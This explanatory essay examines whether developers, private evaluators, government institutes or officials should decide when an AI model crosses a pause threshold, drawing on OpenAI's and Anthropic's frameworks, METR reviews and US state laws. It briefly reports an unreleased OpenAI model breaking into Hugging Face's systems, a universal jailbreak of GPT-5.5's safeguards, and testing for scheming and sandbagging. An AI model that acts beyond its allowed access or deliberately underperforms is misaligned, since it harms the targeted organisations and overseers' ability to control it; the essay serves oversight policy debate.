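# Letting external evaluators decide when an AI pause threshold has been crossed

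## What a threshold ruling is and who makes it now

A threshold ruling is a decision about whether an AI model has reached a level of dangerous ability at which its developer promised to add safeguards or stop work. The developer now makes that decision about its own model. Various proposals would give that decision to a private testing organisation, a government institute or elected officials.

The promises are in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers explain which dangers they watch for, how they test for them and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI, counts twelve companies that published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The frameworks use "if-then" logic, in which a developer must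 have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a described level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold. Some add a conditional pause, which is a promise to stop some training or release if a model crosses the threshold without good enough safeguards. Stelling and colleagues think every framework should contain one.

### One threshold and what it requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is a useful example because it is unusually explicit about stopping. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High for a model that significantly increases an existing danger and Critical for one that creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". The framework is concerned with harms on the scale of at least thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of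 billions of dollars in damage.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it fits either of two descriptions:

- Equipped with tools, it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity level, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a novel strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry out the whole attack.

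Anyone applying these sentences to a real model has to decide how many systems count as "many", whether a web browser is a critical system, and whether a model that succeeds once in two hundred attempts has the capability. OpenAI's framework gives no numbers for any of this. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a set of quick reactions to the new version, calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high".

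A Critical ruling requires less than the word "pause" suggests. OpenAI must "halt further development" only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. After that, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it develops the model, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI sets no minimum length for the halt and requires no outside approval to end it. It also does not define "further development", which could mean work on the one model or on everything that builds on it.

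OpenAI had not written the Critical standard when it published this version. The appendix gives example safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

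### Setting, testing, ruling and acting

Evaluating a model against a pause threshold involves at least four jobs, and a different body could do each: setting the threshold, testing the model, ruling on whether the results mean the threshold has been crossed, and acting on the ruling. The proposals covered here would take the ruling away from the developer, though many would leave the developer with much of the rest.

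Under the Preparedness Framework, all four jobs belong to OpenAI:

| Step | Question | Who answers it at OpenAI | What outsiders may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | What level of ability should trigger safeguards or a halt? | The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends changes to the framework; company leadership decides | Give feedback, "where appropriate" |
| Testing | What can this model do? | OpenAI's staff | Run further tests, if OpenAI thinks the case warrants them |
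| Ruling | Has the model crossed the threshold? | The Safety Advisory Group, subject to leadership | Give the group an expert opinion, if it wants one |
| Acting | What happens now? | Leadership, with a board committee overseeing | Stress-test safeguards, if OpenAI thinks the case warrants it |

OpenAI starts testing with automated evaluations. For each one, it picks an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have crossed the real threshold. Testers try to get the model to show everything it can do, which is called elicitation. They use its highest settings, the best supporting software they have and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better elicitation method. If the automated results leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", which might involve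 expert attackers, laboratory studies or an outside evaluator.

In August 2026, a dispute arose over who inside OpenAI now does this work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI says the team remains.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. No test score automatically determines the finding, which "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how sound the tests were. This discretion is reasonable because benchmarks can be too easy, or their answers can leak into the training data, and a mechanical rule would turn such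 flaws into wrong rulings. But it would also let the group dismiss an accurate score.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for complying with Californian and European law, keeps the holistic judgment. It adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out a crossing, even without direct evidence of one. Always doing so would be a rule-out standard, under which a model counts as over the threshold until the evidence shows otherwise. OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution" and doesn't present it as a duty.

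OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes all final decisions, including how much remaining risk to accept. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". So although the group formally determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, a determination that the CEO rejected would probably have little effect inside the company. Above the CEO, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them, but a ruling can take effect without the board's agreement.

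If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's leadership may also lower the company's own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Apart from the announcement, OpenAI again judges for itself whether it has met these conditions.

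In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI ruled both that its Astra model met the Critical cyber threshold and that its own safeguards were sufficient for release.

### The argument for an outside ruling

The basic case for moving the ruling is short enough to set out in steps.

1. A pause is costly to the developer.
2. The wording of a capability threshold leaves room for judgement.
3. Whoever bears the cost of a ruling will tend to use that room to avoid the cost.
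4. So a promise to pause is only as strong as the independence of the ruling.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and OpenAI has supplied evidence for it. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some training and tightened security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone was adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The slowdown was only partial, and one pause in training lasted two weeks. A long halt while competitors carried on would presumably cost far more.

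The second premise also holds for companies other than OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. The scores cover only the documents, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework says, but an outsider would have to rely on the framework to hold the company to account.

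The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the one a developer would contest. The premise can hold without anyone lying, because a team that wants to release a model may look harder for flaws in an alarming test than in a reassuring one, or ask for one more round of evidence. The two possible mistakes also harm different people. The developer loses time and revenue from a false halt, which is a ruling that a model has crossed a threshold when it has not. Much of the harm from a missed crossing, where the ruling fails to recognize that a model has crossed, would fall on people outside the company. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim made the same point when he objected to "a private company grading its own homework".

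A developer can answer that a disaster would hurt it too, through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, and that OpenAI ruled against itself on Astra. These points make it hard to believe that developers will always rule in their own favour. But the premise is only that they tend to, and it would take a series of rulings to show whether that tendency exists and how strong it is.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion claims slightly too much. An independent ruling is no help if the developer controls the tests and shows the judge only some of the results. A developer that controls the threshold can also rewrite it or drop the promise, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. And the third premise applies to any judge with something to lose. A private evaluator that depends on developers for income or access would put that at risk by halting one of them, and a government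 that wants its own country's companies to stay ahead might also lose by ordering a halt. Taking the ruling away from the developer therefore reduces the conflict of interest only if the new judge has less at stake.

### The outsiders who test today

An external evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests models or judges the evidence about them. Two of the most prominent are government institutes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests advanced models before release, under agreements with their developers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government, and its own technical staff test what models can do and how well their safeguards work.

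Among private evaluators, METR is best known for measuring how long a task AI models can complete on their own. It also examined developers' most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that six of its people would spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce builds tools for understanding how AI systems behave. It agreed to a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, as part of the programme. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Pattern Labs in cybersecurity.

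OpenAI had already given external assessors early versions of its o3 model, as well as the final release candidates, according to its answers to a safety questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). The 2026 programme goes further, although NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that CEO Sam Altman had promised.

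None of this lets an outsider make the ruling. OpenAI describes independent evaluations as a "supplement" to those it runs under its own framework. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI tested the model's safeguards and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a general technique for getting around them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but, as Transformer reported, the institute could not verify the final version. OpenAI released the model anyway, as it was entitled to do. The dispute was over safeguards, but the institute would have been in the same position if it had been over a capability threshold. It could report what it found, but it could not withhold clearance, meaning a ruling that work on the model may go on. Apollo Research, which has an obvious interest in the success of outside evaluation, concedes in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*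 (2026) that such evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions.

People who accept that outsiders should test models hold four main views on who should rule on the results. Some think the developer should make the ruling and outsiders should review it. Others would give the ruling to independent private evaluators. A third group prefers a government institute such as CAISI or UK AISI, whose rulings could have the force of law. A fourth thinks that stopping a major AI project is a political decision, which elected officials should make on an evaluator's advice.

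## The view that developers should decide and outsiders should review

On this view, the developer decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and outsiders examine its evidence and report whether they agree. Anthropic and OpenAI already work roughly this way, and the six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 have promised a version of it.

### The developers' case

The people who trained a model usually know it best. They have watched its abilities appear and can often tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a broken test. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how someone working inside the company can watch a model take shape in training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to the staff. An ordinary outside evaluator misses much of this. AI systems are also changing faster than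 the methods for assessing them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* A developer can at least start adapting its tests before anyone else has seen the model.

Developers can also act quickly. They can test during training, when a crossing first becomes possible, and stop a run within hours because they control the computers. OpenAI didn't need permission to pause some of its training after one of its models broke into Hugging Face. An outside body would have to gather evidence, hear the developer's reply and write a ruling. Anthropic gives outside reviewers of its risk assessments 30 days to comment, which is reasonable for a long document but far too slow if a model is misbehaving.

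Secrecy is another argument for letting developers decide. Some of what an evaluator needs to know would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Each extra person with access adds to the risk of a leak. If the model itself were stolen, the thieves would have the ability that the threshold was meant to contain.

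Anthropic also says that evaluators inside the company "do not reduce our accountability" and that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. If an outsider could clear a model, the developer might look less hard for problems the outsider missed, and it could point to the clearance after an accident.

These are good reasons for a developer to run tests and be able to stop work, but weaker reasons for it alone to decide whether work may continue. Speed matters when halting a dangerous model, but the developer could still halt one if an outsider could too. Clearing a model is rarely as urgent, except for commercial reasons. The argument that developers know more about their models is also getting weaker as they give outsiders more access. Anthropic now gives some evaluators access like an employee's, and says it wants to close the gap between their understanding of its systems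 and its own.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic used another argument to justify a change to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic says this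 situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It will then require a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
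- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection.

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. But it does not commit to delaying in a close race where at least one serious competitor is careless, which is probably the situation that worries people most. Anthropic also judges for itself whether either set of conditions holds.

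The collective action argument is plausible, but every developer can use it, including the careless ones, and if they all do, nobody pauses. It also assumes that a pause would have little effect on anyone else. A leading company that stopped and explained why might alarm governments or customers enough to slow its rivals, although that would be a large gamble.

More importantly, this argument is about whether to act on a ruling, not who should make it. Anthropic could let an outside body decide whether its model had crossed a threshold and still refuse to pause alone. Such a body might even be useful to Anthropic, which needs strong evidence about its competitors' safeguards to know whether its second commitment applies. A trusted evaluator with access to all the companies would be a much better source of that evidence than anything Anthropic could learn without that access.

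### External review, step by step

Anthropic's main safety document is now the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers Anthropic is considering, the evidence about its models, the safeguards in place and whether the company believes it has crossed any of its thresholds. Staff write the report and collect internal criticism. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release.

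Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review of its Risk Reports, but it only has to obtain a review when a report meets two conditions. First, the report must cover a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seemed likely to lead to still faster progress. Second, the public version must leave out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess the report's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the CEO, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, can each decide that a report meets this second condition.

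The Trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic added this power in April 2026, according to its history of the policy (2026). Without such a request, a model that crossed only the biological weapons threshold would not require an outside review.

The first condition depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic decides that. If the company wrongly concluded that a model had not crossed the automated research threshold, it would also remove its duty to bring in the reviewer who might notice the mistake. Anthropic can also change the threshold. In July 2026 it clarified that the doubling test would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. There is a case for this, since the aim is to catch runaway acceleration, and Anthropic disclosed the change and admitted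 that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But when Anthropic changes the threshold, it also changes when it must accept outside scrutiny.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability tests and the ways such tests can give misleading results. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also says reviewers should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success.

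Reviewers receive the Risk Report with only the redactions Anthropic needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section, and it expects to spend some time answering their questions. The policy does not promise reviewers access to the model, so they may be judging the company's account of its tests without being able to repeat them.

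Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust. By then, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. Comments can take another 30 days, so the review is likely to appear after the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

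Anthropic asks outside reviewers to publish a report on the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, any disagreement with its main claims and possible ways to reduce the risk. Reviewers also comment on the redactions, including whether the hidden material bears on any disagreement. Confidentiality rules cover things like model architecture and cost, but reviewers can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

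Anthropic's policy does not require it to change its decision, delay a release or even reply after an adverse review. Anthropic says it wants reviewers' judgements to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees, and calls the practice an experiment. The employees could matter because at least 200 of them receive the unredacted report and can compare it with the reviewer's findings. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

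### METR's assessment

Anthropic has already gone beyond the minimum. It says that METR reviewed several of its Risk Reports over the past year. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions.

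The team first studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which bears directly on the automated research threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence a developer can withhold even without a veto. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

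Anthropic's reason is respectable, because a safety assessment that taught competitors how to automate AI research would defeat its own purpose. But the public still has to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers shared its uncertainty about how to put the evidence together.

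The choice of judge matters a great deal because two groups of experts can see the same evidence and remain uncertain. Someone then has to decide whether the uncertainty counts for or against finding a crossing. Under a rule-out standard, it would count in favour. Anthropic's policy leaves that decision to its executives. The company already faced this problem in February 2026, when it ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier AI research threshold but conceded that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder.

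### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and a committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

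The company hires the auditor, who decides whether the controls work, not whether the model is too dangerous. An auditor could find that a company had excellent monitoring and have no say over what the company did when that monitoring showed that a model had crossed a threshold. The findings go to the company's own directors, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them.

The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

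The companies got their first deadlines on 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards that they would presumably check. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The news site Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

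Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define what qualifications an independent auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. If one company hired a demanding evaluator and another hired the firm that helped design its controls, both could say they had kept the promise. Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

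### What developers have said about mandatory review

Developers are more comfortable with review when they control its consequences. The best-known dispute was over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that rules for the most advanced AI should come from the federal government and that a state law could push talent and companies out of California.

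Anthropic asked for amendments that would have the state hold companies responsible if a catastrophe happened, but do much less to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. After legislators made some of these changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it. The annual audit was not the main complaint in either company's letters, so the episode is better evidence that companies resist state enforcement before harm occurs than that they resist auditors. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, California's narrower 2025 law, which makes developers publish their safety frameworks but does not require an outside audit. Some states have since gone further, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the groundwork.

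AI companies' reactions to a June 2026 presidential order fit the same pattern. The order gave national security agencies a 30-day window to examine the most cyber-capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. Companies tend to be polite about presidential orders, so their praise is only weak evidence of what they would say about a binding one.

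Developers have also made statements that support letting outsiders decide, and Anthropic has gone furthest. In the same policy that gives its executives the final decision, it says that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Those third parties would decide which companies had to argue that their systems were safe and "which such arguments are adequate". Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that they do not compete to be the most lenient. It suggests that, in the shorter term, auditors or standards bodies could do a similar job through voluntary arrangements.

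Anthropic's position is roughly that a company should keep the decision until someone can make it for everybody, so it does not defend developer rulings as the ideal. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

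Support for embedding evaluators in AI companies has spread beyond Anthropic. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites public calls for it from five company leaders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The signatories want evaluators to have editorial control, direct contact with boards and protection from retaliation. Companies could redact findings only temporarily, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. A company could accept all these conditions and still decide for itself whether any threshold had been crossed.

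### Does review change what a developer does?

Suppose METR concluded that a new Anthropic model had crossed the automated research threshold, and Anthropic's executives disagreed a week before a rival was due to release a similar model. METR could publish its disagreement, but the executives could proceed anyway. Even if they accepted METR's conclusion, Anthropic's promise to delay would apply only if it had a clear lead or its relevant competitors all had strong safeguards. Neither condition would be met if a rival without strong safeguards had a comparable model. Letting METR decide would therefore not produce a pause in this case unless Anthropic also made a firmer promise about what it would do once the threshold was crossed.

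Anthropic's plans allow it to continue even if it believes that AI systems such as its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry. It can justify this partly with a "marginal risk" analysis, an argument that its own models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already create. It must then discuss its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. This requirement is a real check, and the Trust could ask for an outside review before deciding. But an outside reviewer's proof that the danger was high would not by itself stop the company, because it was already prepared to continue in that case.

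Review can still influence a developer by embarrassing it. A developer that ignores a public warning risks losing customers and staff, and would look much worse after an accident. But these risks have to outweigh the risk of losing the market to a competitor while it waits, and they depend on whether readers can tell that the warning is sound. Heavy redactions make that harder. A warning will probably have more effect if it also reaches someone who can act on it, such as a board with the power to stop a release.

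One plausible argument for review without a veto is that developers will show more to an evaluator who cannot stop them. An evaluator with a veto but poor access might well be worse than one with good access and no veto. The argument would be more convincing if the present arrangement produced full openness, but METR had no power to halt anything and still could not publish most of its best evidence.

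The GPT-5.5 case gives a rough idea of what review can achieve. UK AISI's jailbreak finding had no legal force. OpenAI apparently improved its safeguards in response, but did not hold the release until the institute had checked the fix. Waiting would probably have been a far smaller burden on OpenAI than halting a major training run.

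## The view that independent private evaluators should decide

Supporters of this view think a non-governmental organisation with no stake in a model's release should decide whether the model has crossed a pause threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that independent bodies must make this decision because AI companies' commercial interests depend on continuing development.

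The essay is about the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model meets it if it does AI research better than the best humans, or if progress becomes so fast that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time and keeps this up for several months. The essay first objects that the second test comes too late. If "several months" means six, then before crossing the threshold OpenAI would have made as much progress as used to take two and a half years (the essay rounds this to three).

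The other complaint is that nobody could measure the speed-up. OpenAI doesn't define a generation or explain how to compare one release with another. Even for the efficiency of a model's initial training, which the essay treats as the best-measured trend, the research group Epoch AI estimates the pace at anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months. An evaluator might struggle to distinguish a fivefold acceleration from noise. The essay therefore calls for a simpler test as well as an outside judge, and suggests halting once models can complete tasks of a fixed length.

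The essay also lists the outside testers in the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI's account of the model's tests and safeguards. SecureBio and CAISI tested biological risks. CAISI, UK AISI and the security firm Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tested cyber abilities, and Apollo Research looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. Self-improvement was the only category in the framework that no outsider tested. This is a fair complaint, but SecureBio and UK AISI did not decide whether the model had crossed the thresholds in their own areas either.

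People who prefer private evaluators to a government agency usually argue that private evaluators may be faster and know more. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that with a private auditing industry, auditing would not depend entirely on governments' technical skill, staff and agility. An auditor that worked with several developers could also compare them and spread good safety practices among them. A Q&A from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), who is co-sponsoring a federal proposal for private verifiers, calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

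Some developers now accept part of this case. In September 2026, a top OpenAI executive endorsed a measure that would make AI companies submit their technology to outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### Who would hire the judge, and who would obey it

An independent evaluator still needs someone to certify it, hire it and pay it, and a developer may or may not have to obey it. The main designs differ on all of this:

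| Design | Who accredits the evaluator? | Who selects it? | Who pays? | Does its finding bind the developer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared auditor (2023 proposal) | Nobody | The participating developers | Presumably the developers | Yes, by contract |
| Accredited auditing firms (January 2026 proposal) | An accreditation programme, with an oversight body above it | Mostly left open, with standard contracts to discourage shopping around | Left open, with a preference for someone other than the developer | No |
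| State-designated verifiers (California law) | A state agency | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company may pay | No |
| Federally licensed verifiers (draft US bill) | CAISI | The developer, which must retain at least one | Presumably the developer | The verifier would assess the developer's framework, not make a threshold ruling |

The shared auditor is the only one of these that would let a private organisation stop development. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that several developers sign contracts with the same auditor, which would run dangerous-capability tests on all their frontier models. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and any similar models. The auditor would then notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models. No developer could resume without the auditor's permission.

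A halt under this design would apply to every company that had signed, which addresses the reason Anthropic later gave for no longer promising to pause alone. Alaga and Schuett also thought using a third party might avoid some of the antitrust problems that arise when competitors agree among themselves to stop work. They expected developers to hesitate over a commitment that might cost billions of dollars. Developers might sign only if they trusted the auditor, the tests left little room for subjective judgement and their main competitors joined.

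In one variation, each developer had its own auditor, and a failure reported by any auditor triggered a general pause. That would give developers more choice, but a company that had fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up. Contracts also have limits because, as Alaga and Schuett say of pausing agreements, a company can often refuse to comply and pay the penalty. At the time, they knew of only one organisation that could do the auditing, ARC Evals, which later became METR.

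Brundage and colleagues describe the institutions in much more detail but would give auditors less power. Their auditors would check whether a developer's safety claims were true and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. They would use confidential information, with deeper access for audits meant to provide more certainty. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in the market they want to create.

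The scheme's most important institution is an "auditor of auditors". It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the firms that audit public companies. An AI version would be a non-profit that could pay staff more than a government agency can. It would write auditing standards for a government to approve, inspect auditors' work, fine those who broke the rules and revoke their credentials. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

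The lead auditor could not own shares in the company, and auditing firms would have to keep audits separate from any consulting. They would also avoid depending on one client for much of their income. In other fields, people often become concerned when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues admit that such a limit may be hard to meet with so few frontier developers.

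An audit under this scheme produces a conclusion, but the developer could continue regardless. Two of the scheme's rules would still be useful to a body that did make threshold rulings. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, so the developer could not safely avoid a finding by withholding evidence. An auditor's conclusion would also lapse after a material change to the system, so the developer could not use an old clearance for a changed model.

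### Licensed verifiers

Lawmakers have shown more interest in independent verification organisations, private assessors that a government licenses or designates. The most ambitious version was an early draft of California's SB 813. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Attorney General would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that failed to meet their requirements. A certificate would have given the developer some protection in lawsuits, so developers would have had a reason to avoid losing one.

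Legislators removed the certificates before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending or removing them. A verifier may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire a verifier. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

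One version of Virginia's bill relied on verifiers licensed by a state technology agency (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), but the act only directs a commission to study whether such a system would work (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Uncodified Acts*, 2026). Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme, which the advocacy group Fathom welcomed.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a stronger federal proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require every large frontier developer to retain at least one verifier licensed by CAISI to assess whether the developer's safety framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", including for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. This goes well beyond checking whether a company followed its own procedures, and the verifier would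 almost certainly have to judge what the models can do. The draft would also restrict state rules for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so it could weaken state requirements while adding federal ones.

### What the rules in force require

No American state law lets an outside evaluator make a binding decision about whether a threshold has been crossed, and neither does the European Union's code of practice. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require large developers to report serious incidents, but not to undergo outside audits. SB 53 also requires them to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators, though a developer can comply by reporting that it involved none.

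Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes as the only American AI law to require third-party audits. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, assesses its internal controls and recommends improvements.

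Because the developer writes the framework, the auditor largely checks whether the company has kept its own promises. If a framework included a commitment to pause at a threshold and the auditor concluded that the company had crossed it without pausing, the auditor would have to report the breach, and the state might seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. Those penalties are small compared with the cost of a long halt. If the threshold were vague, the auditor might be unable to show a breach.

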